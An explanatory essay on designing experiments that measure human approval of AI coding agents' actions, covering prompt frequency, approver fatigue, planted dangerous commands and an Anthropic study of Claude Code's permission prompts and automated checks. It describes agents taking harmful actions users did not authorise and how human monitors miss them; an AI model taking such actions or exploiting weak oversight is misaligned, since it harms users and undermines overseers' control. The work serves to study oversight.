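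Ratios are least useful for comparisons with an autonomous agent, whose human time during the run is zero. In the invented study, 170 of arm A's tasks and 188 of arm B's end without harm. If each of these tasks counts as one point, human time before the handover is measured in hours, and the factor for team size is left out, arm A scores 170/(1 + 0) = 170 and arm B scores 188/(1 + 10) = 17. Measuring in minutes reduces arm B's score to 188/601, or about 0.3, while arm A's stays at 170. The scores depend far more on the choice of unit and the 1 in the denominator than on the agents. Hoque and colleagues also saw erratic ratios early in a simulation when one method used very little human time.

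### The extra effort for each harm avoided

It is better to compare the differences between two arms:

extra effort per harm avoided = (effort in B − effort in A) / (harmed tasks in A − harmed tasks in B)

In the invented study, this is (600 − 0)/(30 − 12), which gives the 33 minutes of approver time calculated earlier, or about 13 after subtracting the repair time saved. The company can compare this number directly with the value of avoiding a harmed task, which it can't do with a ratio of reward to effort.

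The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in harm was roughly 3 to 15 percentage points, or 6 to 30 tasks, so the approver time per harmed task avoided could be 20 to 100 minutes. After allowing for differences between approvers, the interval was roughly 1.5 to 16.5 points, which gives 18 to 200 minutes. If the interval for the difference in harm includes zero, the time per harmed task avoided has no sensible upper limit, because the number of harmed tasks avoided can be arbitrarily close to zero.

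A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing a value for each harmed task and subtracting:

net benefit = *v* × harmed tasks avoided − extra minutes

Here *v* is the number of minutes the company would spend to avoid one harmed task. If *v* is 60, arm B's net benefit, excluding repair, is 60 × 18 − 600 = 480 minutes. The narrower interval for harm gives a range from −240 to 1,200 minutes, so the approvals are probably, but not certainly, worthwhile at this value.

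### The frontier of harm against effort

With more than two arms, it helps to plot harm against human effort for each arm. One arm dominates another if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. The arms that no other arm dominates form the frontier. Among these, the company can reduce harm only by using more human effort.

Suppose the company adds a fourth arm, D, to the invented study, and the agent in this arm asks for approval only before deletions. If half of the harm that approvals prevent comes from merging files, as assumed earlier, arm D takes 1 hour and leaves 21 harmed tasks.

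| Invented study | Hours before handover | Harmed tasks | Hours including repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: autonomous | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| D: approval before deletions | 1 | 21 | 8 |
| B: approval before every action | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| C: autonomous, then review | 10 | 16 | 15.3 |

If we count only the hours before the handover, the frontier falls steeply from arm A to arm D, then much more gently from arm D to arm B. Arm C lies slightly above the frontier, though its difference from arm B could easily be due to chance.

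Including arm D weakens the case for arm B. Compared with arm A, arm B takes 33 minutes of approvals per harmed task avoided. But going from A to D takes 60 minutes and avoids 9 harmed tasks, or about 7 minutes each, while going from D to B takes another 540 minutes and avoids 9 more, or 60 minutes each. A company willing to spend 45 minutes to avoid a harmed task would choose B if it compared only A and B, but it should choose D. Each arm on the frontier should therefore be compared with the one just below it in human time, not always with the autonomous agent.

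When repair is included, arm A is no longer on the frontier. Arm D takes 8 hours of labour in total and arm A takes 10, so arm D has less harm and less labour. The company then has no reason to run the agent fully autonomously, whatever value it puts on harm, unless it cares more about something else, such as how long tasks take.

An arm can also be a poor choice if a mix of two other arms dominates it, even though neither does alone, which health economists call extended dominance. Suppose another method takes 6 hours before the handover and leaves 18 harmed tasks. If the company ran a randomly chosen half of its tasks under D and the other half under B, it would use 5.5 hours and expect 16.5 harmed tasks, both lower than under the other method.

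### A screening trial that measured detection and workload

A Swedish mammography trial shows how to measure human work alongside an outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each examination. In the other arm, AI software scored each examination for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest score and one radiologist read the rest. These radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on riskier images.

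Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard arm. In both arms, 98.5% of women without cancer received a negative result. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

The workload figures come from an interim report on about 80,000 of the women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44.3%. The number of meetings to discuss difficult cases was almost the same (1,584 with AI and 1,576 without), so the work didn't move there. The AI arm found a larger share of cancers with fewer human readings.

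The trial's non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one, is also useful for comparing agents. Lång and colleagues explain that the researchers set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, taking the reduced workload into account. The final ratio of the AI arm's interval cancer rate to the control arm's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI arm met the condition because the whole interval was below 1.20. A small trial that found no significant difference would not have shown this, because its interval could have included a much larger increase.

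A company could test whether checking an agent's work at fewer points leaves harm in at most 20% more tasks than approving every action. If the true rate of harm is 6% with both methods, the limit is 7.2%, and the sample size formula used for equal-effort comparisons gives about 6,100 tasks per arm, before allowing for differences between approvers. Showing that two methods are about equally safe can take far more tasks than finding a large difference between them.

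The time saved depends on how long each reading takes, which Lång and colleagues did not measure. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, so the 36,886 readings avoided would have taken about 738 hours. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) used times recorded in Norway and found a mean of 41 seconds per reading and a median of 25. At 41 seconds, the Swedish saving would be 420 hours. It could be even smaller if most of the readings that AI made unnecessary were of easy, low-risk images.

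The work that follows a reading also affects total effort. Hovda and colleagues estimated that replacing one of Norway's two readers with AI would save 3.3 full-time years of work, reducing screen reading from 9% of breast radiologists' total workload to 4.5%. But if the share of women called back for further tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional examinations would take 4.6 full-time years, more than the AI saved. In the Swedish interim data, radiologists called back 861 women with AI and 817 without it. If each examination takes an hour, as Hovda and colleagues assume, the 44 additional ones would take 44 hours, about a tenth of the 420 hours saved.

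## Varying how often the agent must ask

So far, the invented study has required no approval in arm A, approval before deletions in arm D, and approval before every action in arm B. Guidance frequency is how often the agent must stop and ask, measured as a share of its actions or a number per task. A dose-response design randomly assigns several guidance frequencies, such as approval before 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the agent's actions, to estimate how harm changes with frequency. The name comes from drug trials that give different groups of patients different doses.

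Researchers should record the frequency assigned to each task, the number of prompts the approver answered, and the time spent answering them. The number answered can differ from the assigned frequency because people switch prompts off. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. If some approvers in a study do the same, grouping tasks by assigned frequency keeps the groups comparable, whereas grouping them by prompts answered would compare patient people with impatient ones.

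An experimenter who sets how often the agent asks also needs a rule for choosing which actions it asks about. If the agent asks before a random half of its actions, the approver sees only about half of the harmful ones and can't stop the rest. If software scores each action for risk and the agent asks about the riskiest half, the approver may see nearly all of the harmful actions.

### Three curves with the same endpoints

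Suppose the agent in the invented study asks about its riskiest actions first. The table shows three patterns the company might find with 200 tasks at each frequency. The numbers between the first and last rows are only possible results.

| Actions needing approval | Prompts per task | Approval hours | Harmed tasks: steady fall | Harmed tasks: plateau | Harmed tasks: reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
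| None (arm A) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 21 |
| 25% | 5 | 2.5 | 26 | 16 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| All (arm B) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

As the number of prompts increases, harm falls steadily if the risk scores are no better than chance and approvers stay equally alert. It levels off if the scores are good, because the later prompts mostly concern safe actions. It rises again if the extra prompts make approvers miss dangerous actions. If the company ran only arms A and B, it would see 30 and 12 harmed tasks in all three cases, so it couldn't use the results to choose between 5, 10 and 20 prompts.

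Arm D, with two prompts per task, had 21 harmed tasks, which counts against a steady fall. This evidence is weak because the standard error is about 4 tasks, and it doesn't help distinguish a plateau from a reversal.

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E4, says that testing one dose against a placebo can show that a drug works but "cannot define the dose-response relationship". It asks for at least two doses as well as the placebo, and preferably more, over as wide a range as is safe and practical. Companies had often marketed drugs at doses so high that patients got more side effects but no more benefit than they would have at lower doses. The first AIDS drug, zidovudine, won approval at a high dose, and later studies found that lower doses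 worked as well and were much easier to tolerate.

Labour plays the part of the side effect here. In the plateau column, the last five hours of approvals prevent one more harmed task.

### Fitting the curve

Pharmacologists often describe a plateau with a saturating curve:

harm prevented = *E* × *f* / (*h* + *f*)

In this formula, *f* is the guidance frequency, *E* is the most harm approvals could prevent, and *h* is the frequency that prevents half of *E*. The plateau column uses *E* = 20 tasks and *h* = 10%. At a frequency of 25%, the formula gives 20 × 0.25/0.35, or about 14 tasks, leaving 16 of the original 30. Two arms give only one difference, 18 tasks, which many pairs of *E* and *h* fit equally well. Adding the middle frequencies makes it possible to estimate both *E* and *h*.

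Before fitting a curve, a researcher can test for a trend by drawing the best straight line through all five harm rates. For the steady fall, the line drops by 9.0 percentage points between no approvals and approval of everything, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 14.6. But chance could explain the difference between any two neighbouring rows, including the fall from 21 harmed tasks to 12. The FDA accepts a significant trend without significant differences between individual drug doses, though it requires separate evidence that the lowest dose works if a company plans to recommend it.

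A trend can be significant even when the highest frequency isn't the best. The reversal column gives a significant downward line because the large drop at the start outweighs the small rise at the end. A saturating curve would also miss the rise because it can't turn back up. To find a reversal, the researcher needs a curve that can fall and then rise, or a direct comparison of 25% with 100%. Detecting the difference between 9 and 12 harmed tasks in 200 would take about 3,460 tasks per arm, by the sample size formula used for equal-effort comparisons.

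### Alert fatigue in medicine

Whether a reversal is likely depends on how quickly approvers' attention falls as checkpoints are added. The number of harmful actions they stop is the number they see multiplied by their average detection rate. Doubling the number of randomly placed checkpoints doubles the number they see, so they stop fewer in total only if that rate falls by more than half.

Hospitals have studied a similar problem since their record systems began warning doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts shown to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit.

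If that relationship were causal and held at every level, adding reminders would first increase the number clinicians accepted and then reduce it. With the acceptance rate for one reminder set to 1, two reminders would yield 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 acceptances, three would yield 3 × 0.49 = 1.47, and four would yield 4 × 0.343 = 1.37. Acceptances would peak at about three reminders per visit, close to the median of 3.2 that clinicians received.

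There is good reason to doubt the causal reading. The number of reminders was not assigned at random, and an ignored reminder may return at the next visit, so ignoring reminders can also increase their number. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of how many patients a clinician saw, and no steady decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders. They cite one study in which responses to an alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but also a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Overriding an alert is also often the right decision, so the acceptance rate does not measure detection.

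Other evidence from hospitals is also inconclusive. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. But busier wards may have both more alerts and less time for each, and the nurses rated their own vigilance. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts unread, but removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what they prescribed. The removed alerts had apparently had little effect, which fits a plateau, but this result doesn't show whether physicians read the remaining alerts more carefully.

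### Anthropic's study of approval prompts

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. It published the results in August 2026 along with its decision to make automated review the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

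The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they refused only 6 of the 116 that the check allowed. Adding a person as attentive as the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

These results don't measure what careful review can achieve. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the company's check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August study doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which a full comparison would need.

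Detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the published description doesn't establish it. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, or how many testers reached 50 prompts. Given the overall detection rate of 13.6%, at most about 28% of testers, or 300 people, got the dangerous prompt after the 50th prompt, if detection before that point averaged no more than 17%.

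Those 300 may have been a different kind of tester. Suppose careful testers stop 20% of dangerous commands and hurried ones stop 5%, and neither group changes during the session. If four-fifths of the people tested early are careful, the early rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If only hurried testers get through 50 prompts, the late rate is 5%. These rates match Anthropic's without anyone getting tired. To rule this out, a study could give everyone the same number of prompts and randomize where the dangerous one appears.

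The testers' situation may also have affected how careful they were, but its overall effect is unclear. They worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't destroy their own code, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of 107 practitioners who use agents in their jobs said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. More than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, so detection at work may depend heavily on what the agent is asking to do.

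### What usage figures can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic suggests that such a high approval rate means many users click without reading. This may be right, but the 97% is weak evidence for it, because a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99% of them if 1% were dangerous.

Plans come up for approval less often than single commands, but they also cover more work, and users may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they have noticed a danger. The contrast between the two therefore doesn't show that people think harder when the agent asks less often. To test the effect of frequency, a researcher would have to keep the kind of request the same and change only how often it appears.

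Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the severity, and all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose both modes have the same number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each mode contain serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the harmful sessions make up 6.3% and 2.4% of those flagged, even though the modes are equally safe.

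### A hundred actions, two of them dangerous

The testers' two detection rates can still illustrate how frequency and placement interact. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, 2 of which are dangerous and occur at random positions. Suppose also that an approver stops 17% of the dangerous actions that appear in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those that appear later.

If the agent asks before a random 50 actions, the approver sees one dangerous action on average and stops an average of 0.17 dangerous actions. If it asks before all 100, the approver stops an average of 0.17 in the first 50 prompts and 0.05 in the other 50, for a total of 0.22. If it asks before 50 actions chosen to include both dangerous ones, the approver stops an average of 2 × 0.17 = 0.34. Doubling the number of prompts therefore increases the number of dangerous actions stopped by about 29%, while choosing the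 50 actions to include both dangerous ones doubles it.

| Prompts | Approver time at 9 seconds each | Dangerous actions stopped: sudden drop in detection | Dangerous actions stopped: gradual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50 | 7.5 minutes | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| All 100 | 15 minutes | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 50 that include both dangerous actions | 7.5 minutes | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The last column assumes that detection falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts, averaging 11%. Doubling the prompts then stops about 45% more dangerous actions, while better placement still stops twice as many. The labour comparison also favours better placement. If detection drops suddenly instead, the second 50 prompts take 7.5 minutes to stop 0.05 dangerous actions, or 150 minutes per action stopped. Fifty well-placed prompts take 22 minutes per action stopped, plus any human time spent identifying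 the risky actions. Even with the best placement, about 1.7 of the 2 dangerous actions go ahead.

Fatigue that builds up during a session flattens the curve in this example but can't reverse it, because dangerous actions stopped earlier stay stopped. The curve can reverse only if frequent prompts make people less careful from the start, perhaps because they expect a hundred prompts or got used to clicking through them in previous sessions. If approvers who faced 100 prompts stopped only 8% of dangerous actions throughout, they would stop 0.16 on average, slightly fewer than approvers who faced a random 50. A study that tests each person in one short session could easily miss this effect.

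### Rare errors and planted ones

People also miss dangerous actions because such actions are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there (Hedges' *g* of −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller.

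The effect also appears in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session. Expert readers missed a much larger share of the cancers during ordinary screening than in the session where half the scans showed cancer.

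How rarely problems came up may help explain why approvers did so much better in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment went beyond the task, while Anthropic's testers encountered one planted danger in each session. The tasks and the people also differed, so rarity can't explain the whole gap.

Planting errors is the obvious way to measure detection, but it makes errors more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter T that was present in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, raised that share to 25%, and people found more of the targets in the original 250. A later experiment in the paper suggests that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback. The benefit was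 mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a similar effect among 290 people who labelled images of blood cells on a commercial platform. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. When the share of cancerous cells in these images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest but raised more false alarms.

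Planting errors in a study of approvals can therefore raise the detection rate that the study measures. If 2 of an agent's 100 actions are dangerous and a researcher replaces 8 harmless prompts with planted errors, 10% of the prompts are dangerous instead of 2%. Companies could plant errors permanently to keep approvers alert, as airport security does by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. However, according to the title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

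If the number of planted errors stays fixed, their share of prompts falls as the agent asks more often. Two planted errors make up 20% of 10 prompts but only 2% of 100. The detection rate could fall just because errors are rarer, and the researcher would wrongly blame fatigue. If the agent chooses at random which actions to ask about, the share of dangerous prompts should be the same at every frequency. If it asks about the riskiest actions first, dangerous prompts are more common at low frequencies, and planted errors should be too.

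Planting one error per person, as Anthropic's vendor did, disturbs attention least but requires many people. If people detect about 14% of planted errors, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 180 people at each frequency, or 900 for five frequencies. The study should also tell approvers no more about their mistakes than they would learn at work. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with a larger shift towards answering that nothing is there.

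### Assigning frequencies to people

A researcher can assign each approver one request frequency or have everyone work at several. Assigning only one prevents habits formed at one frequency from affecting work at another, but differences between approvers add noise. Having everyone work at several frequencies removes most of that noise and can also show whether some people tire sooner than others.

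When the same person works at several frequencies, habits from one can carry over to the next. An approver who spends the morning clicking through 200 prompts may click through the afternoon's 20 just as quickly. The FDA recommends this kind of cross-over design only when effects appear quickly and disappear soon after the treatment stops. Approvers could work at each frequency on a different day, with the order randomized and balanced so that each frequency comes first equally often. If the first day's results differ from later ones, the first day's are safer to rely on because nobody has yet worked at another frequency. Some designs shorten the study by having each person work at only two or three of the five frequencies.

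A company might prefer to require approval for every action at first, then for fewer as staff gain confidence. This is a sensible way to introduce an agent but a poor experiment, because by the time approvals become less frequent, the staff have also learned the job. Drug trials that raise every patient's dose on a fixed schedule have the same weakness. The FDA notes that such trials can't, on their own, separate the effect of a higher dose from that of more time on the drug.

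The comparison becomes more misleading if how often the agent must ask depends on what it does. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approvals after repeated blocks. Sessions with many prompts are then the ones in which the agent was already behaving badly, so approvals could appear to cause harm. Similarly, in drug trials, increasing the dose only for patients who don't respond can make high doses look less effective than moderate ones. Recorded runs can't solve the problem, because an approver's refusal changes what the agent does next.

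The arms should also differ only in how often the agent asks. Two of the designs in Yan's experiment, one with standing rules and one in which a model chose what to ask, produced nearly the same number of prompts and took similar amounts of time. Yet people who wrote rules blocked about 14.5 percentage points less overreach. Of these 35 people, 19 had joined in a later round of recruitment that assigned everyone to that design. Among participants whom Yan had assigned at random, the gap was 19 points. A line through these designs would therefore not be a dose-response curve.

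### Frequency, session length and total prompts

An approver may answer many prompts because the guidance frequency is high, the session is long, or both. A factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, can separate the effects of frequency and session length, much as drug researchers separate the size of a dose, the time between doses and the total a patient has taken.

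| Prompts answered | Session of 40 actions | Session of 160 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before 25% of actions | 10 | 40 |
| Approval before every action | 40 | 160 |

Two of the four groups answer 40 prompts each, one at every action and the other at every fourth action. If their detection rates are the same on the last ten prompts, the total number of prompts probably matters more than how often they come. If detection is lower in the group prompted at every fourth action, whose session is longer, time at the screen may be tiring people even though they make the same number of decisions. The company could then reduce fatigue by shortening shifts without changing how often the agent asks.

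Approvers may spend longer on each prompt when there are fewer, so the comparison also needs to control total time. The company could give approvers 3 minutes per task at every frequency, which allows 90 seconds per prompt for 2 prompts, 36 for 5, 18 for 10, or 9 for 20. If 5 prompts of 36 seconds leave less harm than 20 prompts of 9 seconds, a few careful decisions are a better use of the time than many quick ones. The prompts should let approvers open files and inspect the folder, because otherwise they may have no use for the extra time.

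### An equal-minutes arm at each frequency

A dose-response curve for approvals doesn't show whether the same staff time would have prevented more harm elsewhere, and the company tested this only for ten hours of labour, in arm C. It can add a similar review arm at each approval frequency, with the same staff time as the approvals. The table below uses the plateau pattern for approvals and assumes results for the new review arms.

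| Hours per 200 tasks | Frequency in the approval arm | Harmed tasks with approvals | Harmed tasks with review afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 25% | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| 5 | 50% | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| 10 | 100% | 12 | 16 | 4 |

With these numbers, approvals are better at every level of effort, but their advantage is largest at 2.5 hours and shrinks to 4 tasks by 10 hours. Anyone who compared only arms B and C would find the smallest of the four differences and could easily conclude that approvals are hardly better than review. In other cases the curves might cross, for example if approvals work best when staff have only an hour but review does better once they have time to search each folder properly.

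The review arms should get as much time as approvers actually use, which may not be 9 seconds per prompt. The company can measure that time in a pilot, then book staff in both arms for the same number of paid hours. Reviewers also need to be free to decide how to spend those hours. An hour spread over 200 folders allows 18 seconds each, too little for a useful check, but the same hour could cover the 20 riskiest folders at 3 minutes each.

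The full design has nine arms, because the arm with no approvals and no review serves both curves. At 200 tasks per arm, it takes 1,800 tasks and 37 hours of staff time before the handover. A company that can't run all nine should drop some of the frequencies rather than the review arms. For example, it could keep approvals at 10%, 25% and 100%, each with a matching review arm, plus the arm with neither. These seven arms would take 27 hours and still show whether the curve bends and whether the advantage of approvals changes with effort.
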